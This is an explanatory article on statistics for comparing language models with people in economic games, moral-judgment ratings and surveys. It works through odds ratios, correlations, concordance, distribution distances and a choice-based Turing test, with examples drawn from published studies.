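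When the groups are models, extra runs soon stop helping. If 25 models each play a game 1,000 times and ρ is 0.2, the 25,000 answers carry about as much information as 125 independent ones. Ten times as many runs would leave that figure at about 125, because the uncertainty about models in general comes from having only 25 of them. With a single model, a researcher cannot estimate ρ. According to *GYROval*, even 11 to 20 models are too few for standard corrections to work properly, and tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% then actually have a rate of 8% to 12%. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* therefore treats the model, not the answer, as the experimental unit when comparing several models.

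The pooled solidarity odds ratio of 1.93 has a narrow 95% confidence interval (1.89 to 1.98), but the odds ratios of individual models ranged from 0.94 to 2.64. The pooled regression allowed models to differ in how positive they were overall but assumed that they all had the same odds ratio, so its interval reflects the 112,000 sentences rather than the 56 models. The interval would be a poor guide to another model's odds ratio. The 56 models are also not fully independent, since eight belong to the OPT family and another eight to the Pythia family.

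### When a model always makes the same choice

People rarely all make the same choice in an economic game, but a model often makes the same choice in every run, and odds ratios then stop being useful. If people cooperate 40% of the time, their odds of cooperating are 0.67. A model that cooperates in 98 of 100 runs has odds of 49, so its odds ratio relative to people is 74. At 99 runs, the odds ratio is 149. At 100 runs, the cooperation rate is only two percentage points higher than at 98, but the odds are 100 ÷ 0 and the odds ratio has no finite value.

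Statisticians call this separation, because a factor in the regression (here, whether the player is the model) perfectly predicts the answer. Logistic regression looks for the coefficient that makes the observed data most likely. When the model gives the same answer every time, a larger coefficient always fits slightly better, so the software keeps increasing it until a stopping rule applies. The reported coefficient therefore depends on the software's settings as well as the data. Something close to this probably happened in *Outraged AI* (2025), a study of costly punishment. Its coefficient for the model DeepSeek-V3 was 18.33, which is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 91 million. The paper prints an odds ratio of 8.4, which doesn't match that coefficient.

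A huge odds ratio of this kind means little more than "almost always". Penalised regression, which pulls extreme coefficients towards zero, gives a finite answer, but one that depends on the strength of the penalty. Reporting the count and a range for the true rate is usually clearer. A model that cooperates in 30 of 30 runs could still have a true rate of about 90%, since a model with that rate would cooperate in all 30 about 4% of the time. The difference in rates and Cohen's h also remain finite. If a model cooperates 100% of the time and people 40%, the difference is 60 percentage points and h is 1.77.

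Unanimous answers are a problem for equivalence tests too. The usual formula for the standard error gives zero at a rate of 0% or 100%, even though 30 identical answers still leave uncertainty about the true rate. Researchers who use a model's low variation to plan a study will also greatly underestimate how many human participants they need.

### An average over models

The choice of measure is especially important because models differ widely. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of them played for ten rounds. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In experiments where people play the prisoner's dilemma once, they cooperate about 37% of the time on average.

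Affonso calls this a "48-fold" divergence, which is the risk ratio (71.5 ÷ 1.5). The ratio is unstable because the lower rate is so close to zero. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 Nano is 1.0% to 1.9%, and the ratio falls from about 72 at the low end to 38 at the high end. The difference in rates is steadier, at 70 percentage points, and Cohen's h is 1.77. GPT-5 Nano's defection rate is only about 3.5 times that of Claude Opus 4.6.

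The same confusion affects a warning in the paper about upgrading models. GPT-5 Mini defected 93.7% of the time, 1.9 times as often as GPT-4o Mini (49.7%). Affonso writes that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often, but no model could defect much more than twice as often as GPT-4o Mini. The figure of 33 is the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate (50.3%) to that of a different model, GPT-5 Nano (1.5%).

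The human figure of 37% is also only a loose benchmark for these results. The models' rates pool ten games, although Affonso describes them as cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Four of the games are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three are public goods games, and the others include one about whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded. The models also played repeatedly and could see what the other player had done, whereas the human figure comes from single decisions.

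The models did not all face the same opponents, either. Sixteen of them, mostly cheaper ones, played against one another, against themselves and against fixed strategies such as always defecting. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies. This matters because many models respond strongly to their opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after the other player cooperated, but only 4.5% of the time after the other player defected. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 68.5% and 5.1%.

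The overall cooperation rates partly reflect how the opponents played. Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5's. If both models had faced cooperation half the time, their cooperation rates after the first round would have been about 49% and 37%, a gap of 12 points, compared with 32 points between their overall rates. Some of this adjustment may be unfair to Claude Opus 4.6, since opponents that copy its moves cooperate more when it does.

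The average over all 25 models is 39.4%, about two points above the human figure of 37%. Six of the models are within five points of the human figure, but an average can be close to it even when no model is. The four most cooperative models in the study had rates from 69.0% to 71.5%, and the four least cooperative had rates from 1.5% to 15.1%. These eight alone average 39.1%, although the closest of them to the human figure is 22 points away. The average also depends on which models are tested. Cooperation rose from 8.3% to 56.8% between Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, while it fell across several of OpenAI's small models.

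A model with a human-looking cooperation rate may have reached it in an unusual way. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time and Mistral's Ministral 14B 37.5%, but Claude Haiku 4.5's rate varied more from one play of a game to the next. Its standard deviation was 39 percentage points, compared with 19 for Ministral 14B, which means that Claude Haiku 4.5 often cooperated nearly throughout or hardly at all. Models also differ from people in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, when retaliation is no longer possible. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in that round, but none of the nine models for which Affonso reports round-by-round rates fell in that range. Five cooperated in less than 2% of final rounds, and the other four in 32% to 59%.

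## What a correlation with human answers shows

Rates and odds ratios compare a model with people on a single choice. Many studies instead use a set of items, each a question, scenario or version of a game, and summarise the result with a correlation. The researcher pairs the average human answer to each item (the item mean) with the model's answer and calculates how closely the two rise and fall together. Published correlations are often above 0.9. A correlation that high shows that the model orders the items much as people do, but its answers can still be far from the human ones. The size of the correlation also depends heavily on which items the researcher chose.

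### The right order with the wrong answers

Suppose people cooperate 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of the time in five games, and a model cooperates 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80% of the time. Pearson's correlation is

r = cov(h, m) ÷ √[var(h) × var(m)]

where h stands for the human rates and m for the model's. The variance is the average squared distance of the rates from their own mean. The covariance multiplies the human distance by the model's distance in each game and averages the products. Here the means are 40 and 70, the variances are 200 and 50, and the covariance is 100, so r = 100 ÷ √(200 × 50) = 1. That is the highest possible value, although the model's lowest rate is as high as people's highest.

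The average error measures how far the model's answers are from people's. The gaps are 40, 35, 30, 25 and 20 points, so the average error is 30 points. The slope, cov(h, m) ÷ var(h), measures how strongly the model responds to differences between the games. It is 0.5, so when people's cooperation rises by 10 points from one game to another, the model's rises by 5. A researcher who used this model to forecast the effect of a change in payoffs would predict the right direction but only half the size.

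Lin's concordance correlation puts order, level and range into one number:

ρc = 2 × cov(h, m) ÷ [var(h) + var(m) + (h̄ − m̄)²]

The concordance equals 1 only if the model gives the human answer every time. In the example, it is 200 ÷ (200 + 50 + 900), or 0.17. Most of the shortfall comes from the model's higher average, since lowering all its rates by 30 points would raise the concordance to 0.80. The rest comes from the model's narrower range. The concordance combines both problems in one number, which is a reason to report the average error and slope as well.

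Pearson's r is 1 because adding a constant to every model rate, or multiplying every rate by a positive constant, doesn't change r. Doubling the model's rate and subtracting 100 gives the human rate exactly in all five games, so in that sense the model is a perfect predictor. But researchers need human data to work out this correction, and those who want to replace human participants may not have any.

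Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, also ignores the distances between answers. It replaces each answer with its rank and then calculates Pearson's r on the ranks. If the model's rates were 60%, 61%, 62%, 63% and 100%, the rank correlation with people would still be 1, while Pearson's r would fall to 0.75. Ranks suit rating scales on which a step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as a step from 4 to 5.

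Which model looks more human-like can depend on which of these measures is used. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, had four models rate the morality of 144 short scenarios from −4 to 4. GPT-5 had the highest correlation with the human item means, at 0.97, but Qwen-3-32B had the smallest mean squared error, at 0.57 compared with 1.00 for GPT-5. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports similar measures for two small models used as graders. Their correlations with human scores were fairly close, at 0.28 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-7B, but LLaMA-3-8B scored 23 points too high on average and Qwen2.5-7B less than 10. The two models also correlated more with each other (0.53) than with people, so checking one against the other would have overstated their agreement with people.

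Correlations also tend to overstate how well models match human raters in essay marking. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) found that correlations were slightly higher than weighted kappa, which measures agreement on the scores themselves.

### Raising the correlation without improving the model

A correlation depends on the size of a model's errors relative to the differences between items, so the same errors produce a higher correlation when human answers vary more across items. Suppose a model's cooperation rates differ from the human rates by random amounts with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the human rates have a standard deviation of 20 points across games, r will be about 0.89. If their standard deviation is 5 points, r will be about 0.45, although the model is just as accurate.

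The same thing happens when researchers pool different tasks. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns that its models' pooled consistency can look excellent largely because tasks with clear differences between items dominate the result. By contrast, when people and models give nearly everything top marks, there is little variation for a rank correlation to measure, as happened with one of the qualities rated in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026).

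With very few items, even a high correlation may be luck. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compares how people and five models rated the moral character of a doctor who learned of a colleague's fraudulent billing. The doctor either kept quiet or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In the main comparison, the models' correlations with people were between 0.90 and 0.95, but each was based on only four averages. If two unrelated sets of four numbers come from normal distributions, every correlation from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so one in twenty will be above 0.90.

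Wu and Dreher therefore place more weight on the differences between conditions. Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.92 with human answers, yet it missed one of the main contrasts in the story: on the six-point scale, it gave the silent doctor 4.09 and the one who went to the newspaper 4.08. The models also rated doctors who reported the fraud as keener to help others than the silent doctor, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, whereas people saw no difference.

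Averaging several answers can also raise a correlation, because the average contains less noise than a single answer. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) measured this effect for model answers. They had ten open-weight models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how positive, concrete or funny each word is, and compared the ratings with published human averages. Each model rated each word five times at temperature 1 and once at temperature 0. The average of the five ratings correlated more strongly with the human averages than the single rating at temperature 0 did, by 0.032 on average. The gain appeared in all ten models and on all 14 scales.

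The gain came without any change to the models, probably because an average keeps information that a single answer loses. If a model gives a rating of 4 a 60% probability and a rating of 5 a 40% probability, it will always answer 4 at temperature 0, but many samples will average about 4.4. The gain is small compared with the models' overall correlations with people, which ranged from 0.48 to 0.67.

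Averaging the human answers can matter much more. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, the mean rank correlation between pairs of human experts was only 0.16. The model's correlation with the average of all 16 experts was much higher, and the paper concludes that the model agreed with the group more consistently than the experts agreed with one another. But an average, like a majority answer, is easier to agree with than an individual. If any two people correlate at r, one person's expected correlation with the average of k others is

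r√k ÷ √[1 + (k − 1)r]

With r = 0.158 and k = 15, this is about 0.34. An ordinary panel member would therefore also have seemed to agree with the group about twice as well as with any one colleague, so the model's correlation with the group had to exceed 0.34.

Dillion and colleagues found a similar gap in an international survey about family values. When Llama-3.3-70B was given individual participants' demographic details and answered 36 questions as each of them, its correlation with their real answers was 0.28. When it estimated the average answer in each country, the correlation was 0.50. The prompts differed, so averaging may not explain the whole gap. The same noise affects correlations over individual game decisions. A correlation across people within one item instead tests whether the model can predict who will give which answer.

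The choice of extreme items can affect the correlation most. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) used 30 moral scenarios from earlier research, rated from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). People considered 16 of the acts clearly good, with averages from 2.40 to 3.40, and 14 clearly bad, with averages from −3.49 to −1.96, so no act had an average near the middle of the scale. GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.99 with the human averages, but a program that gave every good act a 4 and every bad act a −4 would also have a correlation of 0.99.

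GPT-4o-mini did little better than that program. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with people's ratings among the bad acts and about −0.1 among the good acts. (With only 16 good acts, the true figure could be as high as 0.4.) Its ratings were more extreme than people's for 29 of the 30 acts and were off by 0.9 points on average. It could tell good acts from bad ones, but the near-perfect overall correlation is no evidence that it could judge how good an act was.

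### The rewording experiment

The 30 scenarios came from a set of 464 on which Danica Dillion and colleagues had tested GPT-3.5 in 2023. They found a correlation of 0.95 between its ratings and people's, which many researchers took as a sign that models might replace some human participants. Schröder and colleagues suspected that the models were responding to familiar wording rather than to its meaning. If so, a small change in wording that greatly changed the meaning should shift people's ratings much more than the models'.

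They rewrote each scenario but kept most of the words. A campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became a campaign to release rightfully convicted ones. Someone who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him", a change of one letter. They then randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original scenarios or the new ones. They gave the models the same instructions, which warned that some of the behaviour might seem bizarre, along with a few example ratings. Each model rated each scenario ten times.

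People's average rating of the prisoner campaign fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.86 to 3.81. For the beard, people's average rose from −2.94 to 0.48, and GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. When the traps were set for rats instead of stray cats, people's average rose from −2.78 to 1.24, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.96 to −1.59. Across the 30 pairs, people's average switched between good and bad eight times, and GPT-4o-mini's never switched.

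| | Correlation between the two versions | Average change in rating | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | 2.20 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.80 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B that its developers trained further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. The extra training made almost no difference here.

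The evidence of a difference from people is strongest for the two GPT models. Only their correlations between original and reworded ratings differed significantly from the human figure of 0.54 after correction for multiple tests. With 30 pairs of scenarios, the non-significant results for Llama and Centaur are weak evidence that they respond as people do. Schröder and colleagues also fitted lines predicting the reworded ratings from the original ones. For both Llama and Centaur, separate lines for the model and for people fitted significantly better than a shared line.

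Rewording the scenarios brought the human averages closer together, reducing their standard deviation from 2.9 to 1.3. This alone would have lowered the models' correlations with people. But if GPT-4o-mini's errors had stayed the same size, its correlation would have fallen only from 0.99 to about 0.95. It fell to 0.53 because the errors became much larger.

### Exposure to the test items

One possible cause is that the original scenarios were in the models' training data. Psychologists often publish their materials along with the average ratings, so the ratings may have been there too. A model that has memorized a scenario and its average rating can give a human-like answer without taking the facts of the scenario into account. It might then give much the same rating to a near-copy.

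Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested for this kind of exposure in four popular questionnaires on personality, values, morality and dark traits. They removed the key word from each statement, such as "reserved" from "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and asked 21 models to fill it in. The models recovered 39% of the words on average, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 64% and GPT-5 at 79%. Many models could also choose answers that gave a specified score. When given a target score for each statement, GPT-5 missed it by an average of 0.10 points, compared with 1.73 for random answers on a five-point scale.

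Some of this may be skill rather than memory, since a good reader can guess some of the missing words, and no model known to be free of exposure is available for comparison. Nearly all the models could also identify the trait a statement measures, but so could many people who had never seen the questionnaire. Han and colleagues did not test whether familiarity changes a model's answers, and they did not test the moral scenarios, so exposure is a plausible but unproven explanation for the rewording result. It is also incomplete, because remembering the beard scenario would explain a human-like rating of the original, but to rate the new version at −3.82, the model must also have given the word "shave" little or no weight.

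### Replies to the rewording experiment

The 2026 paper by Dillion and colleagues is partly a reply, and its first author also led the 2023 study. They object that many of the reworded scenarios were incoherent. In one, a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, someone closes a lift door before an elderly mosquito can get in. A mismatch with human ratings is weak evidence against a model if people don't know what to make of the scenario. The paper reports that models match people better on scenarios people find clear.

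This objection is fair for the kitten and mosquito scenarios, but the ones about trapping rats and freeing people who were rightly convicted are not confusing. People disagreed more about the new scenarios, but about 187 people rated each version, so the averages should be accurate to within roughly 0.3 points. Noise in the human data therefore cannot explain most of the drop.

Dillion and colleagues also ran their own test, for which they wrote new versions of 72 of the original scenarios. Each new version changed how much help or harm the act caused, how vulnerable the other person was, or whether the act was intentional. A sample of 727 Americans rated the scenarios. The correlations of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B with the human averages were 0.97 to 0.98 for the originals and 0.89 to 0.95 for the new versions. This drop is much smaller than the one Schröder and colleagues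 found. Newer models can't explain the difference, because both studies tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, whose correlations on the earlier study's reworded scenarios were only 0.46 and 0.53.

The items probably account for most of the difference. Schröder and colleagues kept nearly all of the original words to catch a model that relies on them. The new scenarios changed the wording as well as the meaning, so they are a better test of whether models can judge unfamiliar but sensible scenarios, but a weaker test of whether familiar wording can mislead them. Both results can therefore be true, and a defender of the 2023 study can reasonably say that models predict average moral judgments well when scenarios are clear and conventionally worded. That could be useful for piloting a study, though relying on models is riskier when the experiment depends on changing one word.

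The models also look worse when judged by their errors than by their correlations. On the new scenarios, their mean squared errors ranged from 0.61 to 2.29, which means their answers were typically off by about 0.8 to 1.5 points. When Dillion and colleagues split the human sample at random, the averages of the two halves differed by only 0.23 points.

### A test on unpublished data

Using human data that no model could have seen removes most of the worry about exposure. The survey on family values nearly meets this condition, because its results came out in August 2025, after the training data for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B ended. The models' correlations with the country averages were 0.60 and 0.50. These are far below the correlations for moral scenarios, but the questions were also very different, so exposure may not explain the gap.

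*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how a high correlation can coexist with a poor match on everything else, although it concerns purchases of instant noodles rather than social preferences. It used a previously unpublished experiment from 2010, in which 52 Koreans in their twenties considered 12 promotions, with four kinds of offer for each of three brands. For each promotion, they said whether they would buy noodles, which brand and how many packs. Ten models then answered as each of the 52 people, five times per promotion.

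The models did best on brand choice. Four had correlations above 0.85 with the human pattern across brands and promotions, and the best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, reached 0.957. The prompt helped them by including each person's stated preferences among the three brands.

Whether people would buy at all was harder to predict, because they said yes about 95% of the time and their answers varied little. Four models said yes to every promotion, so their answers had no variance and their correlations with the human answers were undefined. GPT-5.2's correlation was −0.20, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro's was positive and statistically significant, at 0.59.

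For the number of packs, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation with the human averages, at 0.77. Moon and colleagues also measured how well the models reproduced the spread of people's answers. They used the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average number of packs by which answers would have to change to turn the model's distribution into the human one. As a baseline, they pooled all the human answers and used that distribution for every promotion. The baseline's average distance from the human answers was 0.64 packs, compared with 1.47 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the closest model. The baseline also predicted the average number of packs better than any model, with an error of 0.58 packs compared with 0.73 for the best model, Qwen3-VL-8B. But because the baseline is the same for every promotion, it can't correlate with the human averages.

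The baseline had two advantages. It was built from the same human answers it was tested on, and the promotions changed people's behaviour only modestly, so ignoring them added little error. Models might compare better in an experiment with larger effects. Moon and colleagues also tried the opposite kind of predictor, which always gives the average human quantity for each promotion. Its correlation with the human averages is 1 and its error is zero, but because its answers don't vary within a promotion, it is 2.67 packs from the human distribution, further than eight of the ten models.

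## Comparing whole distributions of choices

A correlation across items uses one human average per item, so it cannot show whether a model reproduces the differences between people on any single item. Researchers test this by comparing the full spread of answers. Suppose that in a dictator game with $100, 40% of people give nothing and 60% give $50, which makes the human mean $30. A model that always gives $30 matches this mean but makes a choice that no person makes, while a model that always gives $50 misses the mean by $20 but does what most people do. Which model is closer to people therefore depends on the measure.

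### Three measures

The simplest measure is the ratio of standard deviations, which divides the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of people's answers. A ratio below 1 means that the model's answers vary less than people's. In the example, people's standard deviation is √(0.4 × 30² + 0.6 × 20²), or about $24.50. Both models have a standard deviation of 0, so their ratios are also 0. A ratio of 1 would not prove that the distributions match. A model that gives nothing in 60% of runs and $50 in 40% has the same standard deviation as people, although 40% of people give nothing and 60% give $50.

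Earth mover's distance is another name for the Wasserstein distance from the noodle experiment. It treats one distribution as piles of earth and asks how far, on average, the earth has to move to form the other. For amounts of money, the formula is

EMD = Σ |F(x) − G(x)| × step,

where F(x) is the share of people who give x or less, G(x) is the same share for the model, and the step is the gap between neighbouring amounts. To turn the human distribution into the model that always gives $30, 40% of the choices have to move by $30 and 60% by $20. The distance is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 20 = 24. For the model that always gives $50, only the 40% who give nothing have to move, so the distance is 0.4 × 50 = 20. By this measure, the model with the wrong mean is closer to people. No other constant answer would do better, because the distance from a constant is smallest at the human median, which here is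 $50.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how often each answer occurs. If pₖ is the share of people who choose answer k, qₖ the model's share and mₖ the average of the two, then

JS = ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ ÷ mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ ÷ mₖ).

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common.

| Model | Gap in means | Ratio of standard deviations | Earth mover's distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
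|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives $30 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 1 |
| Always gives $50 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.24 |
| Gives nothing in 60% of runs, $50 in 40% | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.03 |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence does not depend on how far apart two answers are. A model that always gave $49 would also score 1, the worst possible result, although its earth mover's distance would be only 20.2. The divergence therefore suits answers with no natural order, and earth mover's distance suits amounts and rating scales. Grouping amounts into bins reduces the problem, but the result then depends on where the bins start and end.

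### A Turing test for choices

The best-known comparison of distributions is the study by Mei and colleagues, published in a journal in February 2024. Their human data came from 88,595 MobLab players in 59 countries. Two chatbots, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, played the five games described at the start and a sixth, the bomb risk game, in which a player decides how many of 100 boxes to open and earns money for each one, but loses everything if one of them contains a bomb. They played the prisoner's dilemma for five rounds. The ultimatum and trust games each have two roles, which makes eight roles in all. The chatbots normally played each role in 30 separate sessions.

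Alan Turing's original test asked whether a judge could tell a machine from a person in conversation. Mei and colleagues replaced the judge with a calculation. They drew one of the chatbot's choices and one human choice at random, and checked which was more common among the human players. The chatbot won if its choice was more common, lost if it was less common and tied if the two were equally common. They repeated this 10,000 times for each role. As a benchmark, they also matched randomly drawn people against each other. With the same symbols as above, the chatbot's chance of winning is

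W = Σₖ Σₗ qₖ pₗ × (1 if pₖ > pₗ, otherwise 0).

These are the shares of pairings won against a random person:

| Role | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 45.6% | 14.3% | 39.7% |
| Ultimatum game, proposer | 66.1% | 34.9% | 39.6% |
| Ultimatum game, responder | 38.8% | 23.9% | 41.3% |
| Trust game, trustor | 24.8% | 22.4% | 42.4% |
| Trust game, trustee | 53.0% | 52.5% | 41.3% |
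| Public goods game | 63.4% | 19.7% | 42.9% |
| Bomb risk game | 66.0% | 61.7% | 43.7% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, first round | 3.8% | 10.5% | 24.8% |
| Average | 45.2% | 30.0% | 39.5% |

On average, GPT-4 won 45.2% of its pairings and lost 31.3%, so it passed. GPT-3.5-Turbo won 30.0% and lost 45.3%, so it failed. A player indistinguishable from a random person would win and lose equally often. GPT-4 won more than it lost because its choices were more typical than those of actual people. The results therefore don't support the description of GPT-4 as "statistically indistinguishable from humans" in a summary from the Santa Fe Institute, where one of the researchers works.

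The dictator example shows how this can happen. The model that always gives $50 beats the 40% of people who give nothing and ties with the 60% who give $50, so it never loses. When two random people are compared, each wins 24% of the time and they tie 52% of the time. A model that reproduced the human distribution would get the same result, and so would look less human than the model that always gives $50. Any model that always makes the most common human choice wins or ties every time, however many people choose something else. The model that always gives $30 loses every time, even though its mean matches the human mean.

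For example, GPT-4 offered $50 in every session as the proposer in the ultimatum game. It won 66.1% of its pairings, tied 33.9% and lost none, so $50 was the most common human offer, but only about a third of people made it. In the dictator game, GPT-4 also gave $50 every time but lost 33.9% of its pairings, so people chose some other amount more often than $50.

The same feature counts against GPT-4 in the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperated in the first round of 91.7% of its sessions, compared with 45.1% for people. Because a slight majority of people defected, cooperating could never win. A model that always defected would win 45.1% of the time and never lose, so it would pass easily even though almost half of the people cooperated. As the trustor, GPT-4 usually sent half of its money, while people were more likely to choose one extreme or the other.

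Mei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their judge knows only how people behave. A judge who also knew how the model behaves could identify it more often. In the dictator example, this judge would know that the model always gives $50, while only 60% of people do. The judge would therefore identify the model whenever the person gave nothing, and would have to guess only when both gave $50.

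The researchers caution that a chatbot's choices vary within one subject, while human choices vary between subjects. This limits what anyone can conclude from GPT-4's lack of variety or from a chatbot passing the test. The test measures whether one subject's choices are common ones, and a single subject cannot match the spread of a population's choices.

To summarise the chatbots' behaviour across the games, Mei and colleagues estimated what each player seemed to be maximising. They assumed an objective of the form

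b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff,

where b = 1 is pure selfishness and b = 0.5 gives both players equal weight. For each value of b, they worked out the best result available against human partners and how far each choice fell short of it, as a proportion. They then looked for the b that made the average squared shortfall smallest. For example, a dictator who gives $50 gets only half of what a selfish player could have had, so the squared shortfall at b = 1 is 0.25. The best fit was b = 0.5 for both chatbots and b = 0.6 for people.

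This is weak evidence that the chatbots cared more about their partners than people did. The average squared shortfall for people was 0.04 at b = 0.6 and 0.05 at b = 0.5, so the two values fit almost equally well. In the dictator game, the two payoffs always add up to $100, so b = 0.5 fits every possible choice perfectly and cannot explain why GPT-4 gave exactly half.

### Newer models and the missing spread

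Models from 2026 do even better on this test but still miss much of the human spread. In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) ran eight language models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Gemma, GLM and Qwen families 50 times in seven of the eight roles, all but the prisoner's dilemma. They also tested ten "decision models", a new kind of model that takes a question with a list of options and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. They sorted all the answers into ten bins.

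Several language models won the Turing test more often than people do, and all of them won it more often than the four leading decision models. But the leading decision models were closer to the human distributions, with a significantly smaller earth mover's distance in 79 of 80 comparisons with language models and no significant difference in the other. A researcher who reported only the Turing test would have wrongly ranked the language models above these decision models for simulating a population.

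A low earth mover's distance should also be compared with a baseline. Saxena and colleagues found that spreading answers evenly over all the options was hard to beat in these games, partly because human choices are sometimes spread almost evenly. Even in the two-group dictator example, a model that picked any amount from $0 to $100 at random, using no information about people except the range of amounts they could choose, would have a distance of about 21, which is better than the 24 of the model that always gives the human mean.

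In the games, each language model was a single subject answering repeatedly, so its answers could be expected to vary less than those of a group of people. Saxena and colleagues also ran a test in which each model answered as many different people. They gave the models persona prompts for 1,000 American households and asked how each household would change its spending if its income rose or fell by 10%. They compared the answers with a real survey using Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is related to the Jensen-Shannon measure and heavily penalises a model for never giving an answer that people do give. Giving each answer an equal share scored 0.66, where lower is better. Every language model except GLM Flash and Gemini Argon did worse, with scores from 1.22 to 2.47. The questions were about household budgets, not generosity, but the results show that giving a model many personas does not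 guarantee that its answers will vary as people's do.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the ratio of standard deviations directly, averaged over nine tasks involving economic games, personality questionnaires and the age of respondents. The second column gives the gap between the model's mean and the human mean, as a share of the human standard deviation.

| Model | Ratio of standard deviations | Gap in means |
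|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Centaur | 0.93 | 0.38 |

Claude Opus 5 had the most accurate means and the least variation. Centaur, which was trained on human answers from psychology experiments, had nearly as much variation as people, but its means were no more accurate than the average model's in this group.

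Part of the shortfall may come from the tasks. In most of them, the model had to predict a particular person's answer from limited information, such as their age or their choices in another game. Good predictions made this way vary less than the answers themselves. If the information has a correlation of 0.5 with people's answers, the best linear prediction will have half their standard deviation. A ratio of 0.53 could therefore result from the limited information, from the model underestimating how much human behaviour varies, or from both.

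One of the tasks avoids this complication by asking only for the population's choices in the first round of a game. Even two samples of people from the same population will differ a little, so Huang and colleagues resampled the human data to calculate a floor for the task, an earth mover's distance of 2.0. Among the general-purpose models, DeepSeek V3.2 came closest to people, at 16.9, followed by GLM-5.2 at 20.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 21.3. Claude Opus 5 was at 26.7. Sampling noise in the human data explains very little of these gaps.

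### Advice on questions that divide people

Everyday social dilemmas often have just two options, so the distribution of choices reduces to a single percentage. Taubenfeld and colleagues used such dilemmas to compare 25 models with people. In one, a user's sister has missed the deadline for repaying $500. The user needs the money for a date, but the sister has just lost her job. The user can either ask for the money now or give her more time.

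To write the scenarios, the researchers collected 260 statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and rephrased the 161 that could become advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation to do so. Google's Gemini 3 then wrote 16 scenarios for each statement, each with one action that followed the advice and one that went against it. Three people checked every scenario, and the researchers kept the 2,357 that none of them rejected.

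Ten annotators then chose the better action in each scenario. They came from a pool of 550 people, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each model answered each scenario 20 times at temperature 1. If H is the percentage of annotators who chose the action that shows the trait, such as the more empathetic one, and M is the percentage of the model's answers that recommended it, then

misalignment = |H − M|.

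With only two possible answers, this is the same as the earth mover's distance between the two distributions.

Misalignment was largest when people disagreed most. Where the annotators split about evenly, many models had scores close to 50, the maximum possible for an even split, because each model nearly always recommended the same action. Taubenfeld and colleagues define a model's confidence as the share of its answers that recommend its preferred action, and this was mostly above 90% even in these cases. The models did not all prefer the same side. When fewer than 70% of annotators agreed, even leading models differed in how often they recommended the empathetic or assertive action.

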